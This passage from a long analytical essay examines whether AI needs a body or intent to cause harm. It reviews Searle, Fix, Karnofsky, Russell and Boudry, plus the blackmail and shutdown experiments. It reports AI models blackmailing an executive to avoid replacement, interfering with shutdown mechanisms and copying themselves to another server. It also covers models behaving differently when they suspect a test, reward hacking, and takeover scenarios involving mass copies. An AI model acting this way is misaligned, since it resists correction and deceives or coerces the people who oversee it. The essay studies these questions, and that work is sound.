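Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, so part of the explanation may be that models without hands could not teach manual skills. But the models also recommended the wrong materials and got genetic sequences wrong, which are errors in written information rather than manual technique. Newer models might make fewer of those errors, but we can't tell from the trial how much that would help.

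*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments overestimate the barrier posed by tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. One of its cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out the complex chemistry needed to build a bomb. One success is weak evidence of how often people fail. But the trial measured what ordinary volunteers achieve on average, and a rare disaster depends on an exceptional person, so the trial's result and the paper's argument could both be right.

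People can also pay others to do the skilled work. CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* describes an experiment in which Stanford University researchers used an AI model to design 16 new viruses, and an outside laboratory made them from the genetic sequences. The researchers were specialists who knew what to ask for, but the case shows that the person giving the instructions doesn't have to do the lab work. This makes laboratories' checks on their customers more important.

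### Whether intelligence needs a body

The claim that thinking requires a body has a long history in philosophy and robotics. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human intelligence rests on bodily skill and can't be reduced to rules. Someone entering a kitchen notices the hot pan and ignores the pattern on the tiles without going through a list, because their body, needs and habits already make some things matter. Dreyfus thought a program would need somebody to spell out what was relevant, and that the list would never end.

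The roboticist Rodney Brooks reached a related view by building machines. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he pointed out that evolution took far longer to produce creatures that could move and perceive the world than it later took to produce language and expert reasoning. He inferred that moving and perceiving are the harder abilities. His robots had simple layers of behaviour that responded directly to sensor readings, without a detailed internal model of the world.

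In Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, a physicist who helped set up an AI institute at the University of Surrey writes that AI systems learn about the physical world only through texts, videos and audio, and have never felt gravity or weather. The physicist thinks a truly intelligent system might recognise this and proceed with caution.

Dreyfus's argument applies less strongly to today's AI than to the AI of his time. Engineers then wrote rules by hand, while language models learn patterns from huge numbers of examples, including many that nobody would think to write down as rules. A model can usually tell from a description of a kitchen that the hot pan matters. This doesn't prove that it understands heat as a cook does, but it weakens the prediction that a program without a body would be helpless at such judgments.

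A defender of Dreyfus can say that the model borrows its sense of relevance from people who had bodies. That seems correct, and it may explain why models do badly in situations that few people have described. But a program that finds weaknesses in software can still do a lot of harm with borrowed knowledge. The Live Science author says that the systems most worth worrying about may be "incomplete intelligences acting on narrow objectives". If so, lacking a body could make a system more dangerous in some ways, because it would be capable enough to act but too ignorant of the world to foresee the consequences.

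Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, make a similar reply to people who say that nobody understands intelligence well enough to worry. They argue that a machine could be dangerous simply by mastering the rules of thumb that people use, whatever intelligence turns out to be. Their survey is not neutral, since it sorts sceptical arguments by the mistake each supposedly contains. It quotes Brooks as saying that people confuse recent advances in AI with the much larger task of building "sentient volitional intelligence". His objection is about having a will, which a system might lack even if it had a body.

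### Fix's argument from survival

Blair Fix, a political economist, has built the claim about survival into an argument that AI can't threaten humanity's existence at all. Writing in 2023 on his blog, Economics from the Top Down, he borrowed an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described evolution as producing competence without comprehension. Birds fly without a theory of aerodynamics, and people digest breakfast without knowing how. Fix's argument goes roughly like this:

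1. Living things last because they are competent at surviving and reproducing, and most of that competence involves no conscious thought.
2. AI systems imitate some of our conscious abilities but have none of this competence. People design their machines, repair them and supply the power.
3. There is no evidence that anything but an immense period of evolution can produce a self-sustaining body.
4. So AI systems can't keep themselves going. If people stopped powering and repairing ChatGPT's servers, it would last "a few seconds at best".
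5. So, without a body that sustains and copies itself, the existential risk from AI is "precisely zero". The worst that can happen is that a system misbehaves and people pull the plug.

Step 2 has strong factual support. AI systems need electricity, cooling, networks, technicians and specialised chips. The most advanced chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan, which depend on machines from a single Dutch company. No existing robots could take over that whole chain, from mining to repairs. Robots have improved since Fix gave driving as an example of a humble skill that machines struggle with, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. But driving on well-mapped streets is far easier than keeping a power station running, and the taxis still need people to clean and repair them.

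Step 4 combines dependence on electricity with dependence on repairs. A server stops at once if it loses power and has no backup, but it can run for much longer without repairs. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container of 864 servers off Orkney and raised it two years later. Fewer of the servers had failed than in a comparable group on land. The container still needed power through a cable from the shore, so Fix is right that such a system can't sustain itself. But a system with a power supply could do a great deal before its hardware wore out.

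The last step is the weakest because it assumes that something must be able to outlast people in order to destroy them. Poison gas can kill people without being able to sustain itself. Fix himself mentions that viruses take over their hosts' machinery to reproduce, and viruses have killed enormous numbers of people despite having no metabolism of their own. A computer worm similarly spreads through machines that other people power and maintain. If an AI system killed everyone and then stopped for lack of electricity, it would have stopped too late to save anyone.

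Even if the argument worked, it also could not establish a probability of "precisely zero". On whether machines could learn to sustain and copy themselves, Fix writes "Maybe they could" and then explains how hard it would be, which supports only a low probability. He also accepts that any tool that extends human abilities is dangerous and, in line with the usage view, that the real risk from a hammer, a nuclear weapon or a chatbot is what people choose to do with it. His argument about bodies is supposed to show why the system itself adds nothing to the danger.

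### Extinction and catastrophe

Fix's argument is much stronger if someone can show how outlasting people could lead to killing them all. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, does something like this in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to describe how AI could cause human extinction, with no survivors, through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They did not consider whether an AI system would try.

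Human extinction would be very difficult to cause. A disease that killed 99.99% of a world population of 8 billion would leave 800,000 people, many of them in isolated places, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Firing all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads would be cataclysmic but would probably leave people alive. Engineering diseases or mass-producing greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide could come closer to causing extinction, but both would be immensely difficult.

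Vermeer concludes that to cause human extinction, an AI system would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to carry on without people. Fix's point applies to the last condition. Once society began to collapse, somebody or something would still have to kill the survivors, and a system that depended on working power stations could not do so.

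The condition may not hold for every route. The gases that concerned Vermeer's team stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so once enough had been released, the warming would continue without anyone's help. The main difficulty would be producing them at an industrial scale without being stopped, and an AI system would need a functioning human society to do that.

None of this gives much protection against a catastrophe short of extinction. If an AI system killed ten million people by attacking a power grid or spreading a disease, its own reliance on that grid would not have protected them, because the system needs to work only until the damage is done. Many such catastrophes would not require two of Vermeer's four conditions, that the system adopt extinction as an objective and that it be able to carry on without people. The system would usually still need to control something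 physical, and it might need human help, though people might give that help without knowing what it was for.

A third possibility is loss of control, in which people survive but can no longer decide their own future. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies to Vermeer's team that an AI system in control would not need to hurry. It could make people do the physical work, including work that harmed other people, and any extinction might come much later.

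This reply also bears on a common reassurance. The Live Science author argues that a superintelligent system might see that destroying its own industrial support would be self-defeating. That gives the system a reason to keep people working but not to leave them free, since slave owners also depended on the people they held in bondage. The reply has a gap, however, because it begins after the AI system has taken control, and the difficult part is explaining how a system that people can disconnect would get that far.

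### Karnofsky's population of copies

Holden Karnofsky gives the most developed answer to whether harm requires a body in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. He has worked on safety policy at Anthropic, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking, and was previously a director of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone.

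Karnofsky's argument supposes a system that can do anything a person working remotely at a computer can do, but it doesn't require one much cleverer than people. It relies on the fact that developing such a system takes far more computing power than running it. If training used as much computing as one copy would use in 300 million years, its developer could use the same machines to run 300 million copies for one year. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky arrives at several hundred million copies. That would be more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

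Copies of an AI system could earn money as programmers, scientists or traders, and pay for more computers to run more copies. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. We would worry about them even though they couldn't touch us, and he thinks we should worry about a large population of disembodied AI systems for the same reason.

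The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks that harm requires physical presence, but Karnofsky explicitly supposes that AI systems coordinate against humanity "for some weird reason" and leaves the reason for later. The argument is about what such a population could do and doesn't estimate how likely that is.

The argument also depends on office skills turning into physical power. The professor writing for CNA thinks many stories about AI treat intelligence and power as the same thing. Anyone trying to cover the planet with factories would need planning permission and face protests and lawsuits. Karnofsky replies that the copies could recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises, and that people would probably hand them much of the economy anyway, perhaps including robots and weapons. The experiments on persuasion and the shop make it easier to believe that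 AIs could recruit allies. But they involved small sums, brief conversations and people with no reason to be suspicious, so they provide little support for Karnofsky's other claims.

Upkeep is a problem for Karnofsky too, because the number of copies he imagines makes hiding harder. Several hundred million copies would need about as much computing power as the original training, which means large data centres and large electricity bills. He accepts that people could attack or shut down a few sites that held most of the servers, but argues that the copies could secretly misuse a company's machines or have human allies rent others, and that a modest site could house a very large population. That seems possible only if the copies come to need much less computing power, which he expects their own research to bring about, or if fewer copies would be enough. The argument is more convincing for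 a world that already runs on AI, where a huge data centre would not look suspicious, than for a secret uprising from rented servers.

Nothing like this exists yet. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz that "we are very far away", and that he would worry much more about a virus escaping from a laboratory than an AI system doing so. The 2026 International AI Safety Report also concluded that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, AI would have to become much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down.

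That list doesn't include a body. The closest item is access to real-world systems, which depends partly on people's choices. Dom Selvon, of the technology consultancy Valliance, told ITPro that companies are already "handing software agents real credentials and authority".

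## Whether harm requires intent

The argument that AI can only be misused also depends on AI systems having no intent. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a Computational Complexity blog post about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a typical example of this view. It fully accepts that a sentient AI system that wanted to destroy humanity could do so, but questions whether people should think of AI as having desires at all.

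Someone who makes this point may be denying that AI is conscious, is malicious, has intent or pursues goals. These are separate claims, because something can have any one of these properties and lack another.

| Property | Meaning | Example | What the example lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Felt experience, such as pain | A newborn baby who feels hungry | Malice |
| Malice | Wanting harm to come to someone | A man who hopes his rival's shop will burn down but would never set fire to it | Intent |
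| Intent | Meaning to bring something about | A prisoner who has resolved to escape but has done nothing about it yet | Goal-directed behaviour |
| Goal-directed behaviour | Behaviour that adjusts to obstacles so as to reach an outcome, whatever goes on inside | A homing missile that turns to follow a dodging plane | Consciousness |

An observer can test for goal-directed behaviour from the outside by putting an obstacle in a system's way and watching how it responds. A guided missile passes this test, and its lack of feeling makes the pilot it is chasing no safer. But someone fired the missile at that plane, so the example fits the rule that harm comes from human use. The harder question is whether goal-directed behaviour without intent can lead to harm that nobody aimed at.

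### Searle on real motives

In 2014 John Searle reviewed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the New York Review of Books, in an article called *What Your Computer Can't Know*. He relied on his Chinese room argument. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering messages in Chinese. The answers may be perfect, but the person in the room doesn't understand a word of them, and Searle thinks a computer running a program doesn't either. His argument about danger goes roughly like this:

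1. Only a conscious being can have real motives.
2. Computers are not conscious.
3. So computers have no real motives.
4. A superintelligent computer could set out on its own to destroy people only if it had a real motive for doing so.
5. So there is no real danger of superintelligent computers destroying people on their own.

Searle accepted that a conscious person could program robots to kill every human they recognised, which would be a problem with how people use machines. Peter Levine reaches the same conclusion in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*. He thinks the best computers are no more likely to rise up than the best tables and chairs, and that people should worry about the evil that people do.

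Philosophers have argued over steps 1 and 2 for decades. Levine says the main objection, which Searle doesn't directly address, is that consciousness may simply arise once information processing becomes complex enough. Levine doubts this, because a mouse feels fear and his laptop apparently does not. But this dispute matters less than it seems, because step 4 may be false either way.

Bill Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, disputed step 4. He argued that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour, so computers running the entire world economy would be dangerous whether or not they were conscious. This argument answers Searle, but Hibbard's other warning, that people competing with one another would use superintelligent machines carelessly, does not, because Searle never denied that people could misuse computers.

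In *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, Rob Bensinger replied that Searle had misread Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Searle wrote that if people are worried about a maliciously motivated superintelligence, the malice has to be real. Bostrom, however, was worried about a system that becomes very good at planning and prediction and treats people as resources or competition, without hating them. He called his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia" (the felt qualities of experience), and added in a footnote that whether a machine could have "true intentionality" seemed irrelevant to his concerns. Bensinger's reply disputes Searle's conclusion about danger but not his view of minds.

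Searle denied that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had literally played chess, because it was not conscious of anything. Bensinger takes up this example and asks the reader to imagine standing on a giant chessboard, where a robotic knight steered by Deep Blue might crush them. They would care which positions Deep Blue tended to bring about, and how reliably, but not whether it met a definition of "chess player".

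A defender of Searle could appeal to another of his ideas, that a computer's output depends on an observer for its meaning. COVE's *John R. Searle, "What Your Computer Can't Know" (2014)* explains that, on this view, when a computer adds 2 and 2, the "4" is insignificant until a person interprets it. That may be true of a number on a screen, but if the number controls how many pills a pharmacy machine drops into a bottle, the patient gets four pills even if nobody interprets it.

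Of the replies to Searle, Olle Häggström's *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?* concedes the most. Searle had admitted that a program might in principle duplicate all of a person's outward behaviour. Häggström supposes that such a duplicate has no real desires, only "z-desires" (the z is for zombie), which are structures in the program that affect its behaviour as desires affect a person's. If a person can come to want to wipe out humanity, the duplicate can come to z-want it and will behave the same way.

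Häggström's more modest example is a chess program that improves by playing against versions of itself. Without being programmed to, it may develop a strong tendency to place both rooks on the same file in certain positions. The rooks are just as hard to play against if this tendency is called a mere z-desire. The example shows that a program can acquire a subgoal that nobody chose, but not that the subgoal will be harmful, since this program only plays chess and its programmers chose winning as its goal.

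Software has already caused harm without malice. Bensinger cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because defective code made millions of trades that nobody intended. The cause was neither faulty data nor misuse in the ordinary sense, so the case is an exception to premise 3 as worded. But a defender of the argument can easily add faulty code to the premise's list of causes, because better testing would have prevented the loss.

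### Beliefs, desires and plans

Walid Saba makes a different argument in a column for Communications of the ACM, the magazine of a large association of computer scientists. In Saba's *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, written after the release of GPT-4, he tries to reassure an imaginary aunt who has heard that AI could end humanity. The problem, as he sees it, is that language models lack beliefs, desires and intentions:

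1. To be dangerous, an entity must be able to decide on a harmful goal and make a plan to achieve it.
2. A plan consists of subgoals, and the entity must know that it has achieved one before it moves on to the next.
3. To know this, it must be able to tell what has become true.
4. Language models cannot tell what is true.
5. So language models cannot be dangerous.

Step 1 of Saba's argument uses "dangerous" in an unusual way. He distinguishes being dangerous from being "just something that can cause damage or harm", and puts hurricanes and earthquakes in a different category from dangerous things. One could therefore accept his whole argument and still expect an AI system to do as much damage as a hurricane, so his conclusion that such models are harmless on their own doesn't follow.

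Step 4 was more plausible when language models mainly answered questions. Saba calls them "passive", and a passive model has no way to find out whether its advice worked. An AI agent can find out, because it receives the result of each action. If an agent tries a password, the server either lets it in or returns an error, and the agent's next output depends on which happens. Saba could reply that the model still doesn't *know* that it has logged in, but its next command will work anyway.

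AI agents misjudge their own progress and sometimes report that they have finished work they haven't. These mistakes make long plans less likely to succeed, which limits what an agent could do, but they don't make agents harmless. An agent that wrongly concludes it has made a backup may then delete the original.

The philosopher Michael Huemer offers a better version of this idea in Fake Nous' *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?*. He updates Searle's Chinese room by imagining a person with a book of 175 billion numbers, who spends a million years multiplying and adding to produce one chatbot reply and understands none of it. But Huemer thinks unconscious AI may be more dangerous in some ways, because it makes mistakes that no person would. His example is the Uber crash of 2018, which he blames on the software's failure to recognise a woman walking a bicycle, although the disabled emergency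 brake matters at least as much.

Huemer doubts that an AI system without literal desires could kill everyone. When the Uber car failed to brake, it didn't swerve to follow its victim. Exterminating humanity would take a complicated plan that countered everything people did to stop it. Only a tiny fraction of the sequences of actions a machine might carry out lead to extinction, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if a programming error produced one.

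This argument is strong against extinction by random malfunction but weaker against a system that searches for ways to achieve something. Only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of chess moves beat a grandmaster, and chess programs find them reliably without any literal desire to win. One of Huemer's readers made a similar point, that he had confused consciousness with taking steps to achieve objectives. Huemer is still right that the search needs an objective. A chess program finds checkmate because its programmers scored it on winning, so someone who fears extinction has to explain what objective would lead a system to cause it.

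### Intelligence without ambition

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in 2019, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, argued that no such objective would arise by accident:

1. Intelligence is the ability to gain and use knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It doesn't supply the goal.
2. Living things got their basic goals, such as survival, from natural selection, which also gave some species a drive to dominate.
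3. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so they have no such drives unless people build them in.
4. So an intelligent AI system would not want to take over the world.
5. So people greatly overestimate the threat of an accidental takeover.

Zador and LeCun support step 2 with examples from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans live mostly alone. Zador and LeCun suggest that if people had evolved from orangutans, they might not see an inevitable link between intelligence and dominance.

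People who worry about AI usually accept Zador and LeCun's first step, that intelligence brings no urge to dominate. It is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A 2015 post on Oxford University Press's blog defends the same idea, arguing that there is no reason to expect machines built to make paperclips, fight wars or comfort lonely people to end up with the same goals. By the same reasoning, intelligence brings no concern for people either, which undermines Carl Franzen's hope, in VentureBeat, that a sufficiently intelligent AI would value humanity's survival.

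Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a system would need a rich general intelligence to threaten humanity, and that this would include the ability to reflect on its goals and change them. In a review in *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such self-examination.

The weak point in Zador and LeCun's argument is the move from step 4 to step 5, because something can do great damage without wanting to be in charge. Huemer is right that people are vastly cleverer than ants and haven't tried to exterminate them, but builders often destroy ants' nests without any feelings about ants. Bensinger gives the example of invasive species, which drive their competitors extinct simply by being good at using limited resources.

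### What an optimiser leaves out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also co-wrote *TASRA*, has put this in mathematical terms. In a reply to Rodney Brooks and others that Bensinger quotes, Russell considers a system that maximises a score based on only some features of the world. He says such a system will often push the other features to extreme values, which may be very bad if people care about one of them.

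Suppose a program divides a factory's 100 units of effort between output and safety, and its score is the number of units it assigns to output. The highest possible score is 100, which requires assigning none to safety. The program has no goal of making the factory unsafe, but each unit assigned to safety would lower its score by one point.

The result gets worse as the program gets better at finding high scores. Suppose the program tries random divisions and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, safety gets 50 units with one try, 10 with 9 tries, and 1 with 99 tries. Only the number of tries changes, while the program's objective stays the same and it acquires no new motive.

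The obvious remedy is to include safety in the score, but the result depends on how safety is scored. If a unit of safety earns half a point and a unit of output earns one, the highest-scoring division of effort is still 100 for output and 0 for safety. Requiring at least 20 units of safety produces exactly 20. If *s* units of safety earn 10 times the square root of *s*, so that early units count for much more than later ones, the highest-scoring division is 75 for output and 25 for safety. Any of these might be acceptable if the designer has chosen well. But the factory will put no effort into anything nobody thought to include, such as keeping a nearby river clean.

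Russell said only that this "often" happens. The problem arises when the omitted feature competes with what the program is rewarded for. A program that couldn't affect the river wouldn't harm it, and a far-sighted program would spend something on fire safety, because a factory that burns down produces nothing. But it would spend only as much as improved output, which may be less than the workers would want.

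Something similar has happened with real systems, on a small scale. Bales and colleagues describe an AI system that its designers trained to win a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points. It learned to steer in circles and collect points indefinitely, without winning. They also describe a system that learned to collect shields in a game with monsters and kept collecting them when no monsters were left. In the boat race, the designers had rewarded the wrong thing. The reward in the shield game may have been fine, but the system had learned a habit that made sense only in the situations it trained on.

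Russell's point answers Zador and LeCun's inference from "no drive to dominate" to "no accidental threat". It doesn't show that today's language models are optimisers of this kind. Developers use scores to adjust a model during training, but the finished model doesn't receive scores when it runs and need not be maximising anything.

### The coffee robot

An optimiser can also have a reason to stay switched on, as an instrumental goal that helps it achieve almost any other. Russell's example is a robot that has to fetch coffee and can't do so if it's dead. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals would lead to the same few instrumental goals, such as survival and resources.

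*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a 2019 Facebook argument about this, which began with an article by Zador and LeCun. Russell described a simple mathematical model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. He said the robot would necessarily press the button, without any hatred or survival instinct.

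Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and there is a 1% chance that the human switches the robot off first. The robot's expected score is 0.99 if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button, so it presses the button to gain 0.01 points.

Zador objected that pressing the button is only the best choice in an artificial world where it has no cost. Real people would retaliate, or build robots to protect themselves. This is also correct. If pressing the button carries a 5% risk that someone destroys the robot, its expected score is 0.95, and leaving the human alone is better. Russell replied that his claim was only about the model as he had defined it. The two were to some extent answering different questions, since Russell's proof about a toy world leaves open how common such worlds are, and Zador could doubt that they are common without refuting it. The AI researcher Alex Turner complained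 in his *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that they should have debated how probable it is that seeking power would be the best strategy, or one that systems would learn.

LeCun replied that the robot's interest in survival ends when it has delivered the coffee, which is true of a single errand but not of a standing task such as keeping a website running. He thought only very stupid designers would give a powerful machine an objective without safeguards, and only incompetent ones would make it impossible to add safeguards later. He pointed out that machines are physically vulnerable, just as a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. He also argued that a specialised defensive machine would always beat a general one with similar computing power.

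The reply about viruses supports his opponents on one point, because if a virus, which has no intelligence or motives, can kill a person, then harm doesn't require intent. The reply about defensive machines was a prediction that nobody in the exchange had evidence for.

The main disagreement was over safeguards. In the coffee example, a penalty of 0.02 points for disabling the human would be enough to change the robot's choice. LeCun compared leaving out such a penalty to building a car without brakes. Russell answered that designers leave important things out of objectives all the time. LeCun gave the example of Facebook, his employer, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, to show that people notice bad objectives and change them. Russell replied that Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, which LeCun had said only a stupid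 designer would do.

The example supports each of them on a different claim, since intelligent people do set bad objectives and those at Facebook were able to correct one. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, thought the disagreement might come down to how much risk was acceptable. LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, and Russell was not. LeCun also said that people already use laws to change the incentives of corporations and governments, whether or not an organisation can have intentions of its own.

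In 2019 LeCun also argued that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because systems learned an objective in advance and then carried out a fixed task. AI agents have since weakened that argument. But some philosophers who take the risk seriously also have doubts about instrumental convergence. Bales and colleagues point out that the risk depends on the goals that future systems actually have, which people will partly shape. They add that the thesis could be true of goals in general but irrelevant to those. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who think advanced AI has a substantial chance of ending in disaster, accept that some traditional arguments for the thesis may fail if one assumes nothing about an AI system's goals.

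### The blackmail experiments

Experiments can now test whether AI agents behave anything like the coffee robot. In 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 leading models from several companies. The researchers gave each model control of an e-mail account at a fictional company and a goal, which in the best-known version was to promote American competitiveness. The e-mails showed that an executive was going to shut the system down at the end of the day, and that he was having an affair. Nobody told the models to use this information, but many of them threatened to expose the executive unless he cancelled the shutdown.

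In a simulated test described in Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment", Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, compared with 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In other versions, either a threat to replace the model or a conflict between its goal and the company's plans could be enough to set off harmful behaviour. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

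The rates are high because the researchers designed the experiments to produce them. They removed most of the alternatives and placed the affair and the shutdown close together in a small set of e-mails, where a reader of fiction would expect them to matter. Anthropic acknowledged both problems and said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. Cappelen and colleagues cite an earlier test of Claude Opus 4 as evidence that making AI safe is still an unsolved problem. Anthropic noted that in that test the model preferred milder methods, such as pleading with managers by e-mail, when it had them. The experiments are best read as showing what these models can do under pressure, with almost no indication of how often they would do it in an ordinary office.

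There is also some evidence that the models recognised the test. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was in a test. If the model had been playing along with an obvious fiction, one would expect the opposite. But the model's statements may not reliably show what caused its behaviour.

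Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* criticises such tests as contrived, but it discusses an experiment by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, rather than the blackmail test. Geoffrey Hinton had told a London audience that the chatbot in this experiment copied itself to another server because it didn't want to be shut down. According to the transcripts, the researchers had told the chatbot to achieve its goal of promoting renewable energy "at all cost" and had said that nothing else mattered. They then gave it an e-mail explaining the shutdown and how it might copy itself. Hinton replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals would realise that it had to survive to achieve what people asked of it.

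Melanie Mitchell, whom the article also quotes, thinks this is a mistake about how intelligence works. If you ask a person for a cup of coffee, they don't start accumulating resources and making sure that nobody can stop them. But she concedes that AI systems with access to a bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing". An executive who receives a real threat from a model has the same problem whether or not the model was acting out a story. The objection that the scenario was contrived therefore bears on how likely the harm is, but doesn't show that the harm would need intent.

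Others think the models are repeating what was in their training data. chorrocks, in *Virtual Intelligence and the Will to Survive*, observes that people have been writing stories about machines that fight back since Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* in 1920, and that language models learned from many of them. If so, the blackmail could count as a data problem. It would be awkward to fix, though, because the stories become a problem only when a system trained on them can act, for example by sending e-mail.

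Follow-up work has given mixed results. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple problems to solve on a computer that was about to shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism despite instructions not to, in one case 97% of the time. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of the experiment and found that the resistance they studied disappeared when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task. This suggests much of it came from conflicting instructions.

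Anthropic reported later in 2025 that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost never behaved this way in its tests. But the model also wrote much more often that it seemed to be in a test. Some bad behaviour returned when researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with that recognition, so a low rate in a test is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

### Whether AI systems have a drive to survive

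The philosopher Maarten Boudry has made the most detailed recent case against a survival drive in AI. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) gives the basic argument, which he developed with Simon Friederich. Competition under natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, but AI systems have not been through it. Their development looks more like the domestication of animals, because people keep and copy the helpful and obedient systems.

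Boudry's *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, from March 2026, applies this to the computer in the film *2001*, which kills most of a spaceship's crew when they plan to disconnect it and then pleads for its life. Boudry thinks such stories project animal instincts onto machines. When a reader of the Human Progress newsletter cited the 97% result against him, someone who seems to be Boudry pointed out that the same models comply perfectly when the wording or framing changes. On this view, rewording a prompt would not remove a real drive to survive.

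Boudry distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures from those of AI systems most clearly in *What Does AI Want?* (2026). He argues that evolved creatures have stable drives that hold across situations and belong to a coherent self, while what people call the goals of an AI system are narrow targets that depend on context. He makes a similar point about deception. A moth with misleading wing patterns has no idea what it is doing, but its genes spread if the trick works. Nothing comparable happens when a chatbot misleads someone, because its future doesn't depend on whether they believe it.

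Boudry is probably right that today's models have nothing like an animal's fear of death, and the variation between experiments supports him. But domestication is weaker protection than it sounds, because breeders who select for one trait also get whatever traits come with it. Developers reward models for completing difficult tasks, and a model that works around interruptions may complete more of them, so training could favor this behavior even in a model with no fear of death. A chess program has no evolved survival instinct, but it protects its king in every game because losing the king means losing the game.

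Boudry agrees with Searle's critics that AI could cause harm without desire or intent. A virus may not want to kill anyone, he writes, but it can still cause havoc. He finds even the appearance of deception worrying, since a system could imitate deceptive people, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. He disagrees, however, with people who predict a struggle for dominance.

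The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo goes further than Boudry. He told Quanta Magazine that a system would need a body to care about survival, by which he means a fragile organisation that it has to keep repairing in order to exist. He thinks Hinton is wrong to treat survival as a subgoal, because a machine that really cared about existing would put that before any task it was given, and might refuse to do the task at all. This seems a reasonable account of caring, but Hinton's argument requires only a system that acts to stay switched on. A system can act to preserve something without caring about it, as a chess program does when it defends its king.

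At the other extreme, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever claim that current language models literally have beliefs, desires and intentions. Cappelen and colleagues mention this view in a footnote and say that at least one of them takes talk of AI goals "quite literally". If Cappelen and Dever are right, the premise that AI systems have no intent is false. Searle would say they have mistaken a useful way of describing a machine for a fact about it. The argument about harm doesn't depend on settling this, since Cappelen's co-authors can discuss the same dangers whether or not they share his view.

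Cappelen and colleagues also suggest that how people treat AI systems could affect the risk. If a system constantly faces destruction and replacement, and most of its goals are frustrated, then self-preservation and power-seeking would be relatively more likely to lead to catastrophe. This is speculation about future systems, but it fits the blackmail experiments, in which a threat of replacement was one trigger for the behaviour.

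Boudry's and Cappelen's views have different practical implications. If a model has stable goals of its own, rewording its instructions will do little good, and someone has to change the goals. If its behaviour depends heavily on context, as the shutdown experiments suggest, clear instructions can prevent a lot of harm. But such a model may behave well in a thousand situations and badly in the next because of something as small as the wording of an e-mail.

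## Corporations and states as earlier artificial agents

Oil companies, ministries and states have no bodies of their own, and on many accounts no minds either. Yet states killed tens of millions of people in the wars and camps of the twentieth century, and companies ran much of the Atlantic slave trade. So lacking a body and a mind doesn't make something safe, and it can't be what separates AI systems from institutions.

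Someone who thinks that AI can only be misused can reasonably reply that an institution has the bodies and minds of its members. When an army burns a city, soldiers light the fires and generals give the orders, so the harm comes from people. The reply is right about bodies, because an army starts with thousands of people who can act physically, while an AI system has to find a way to affect the physical world.

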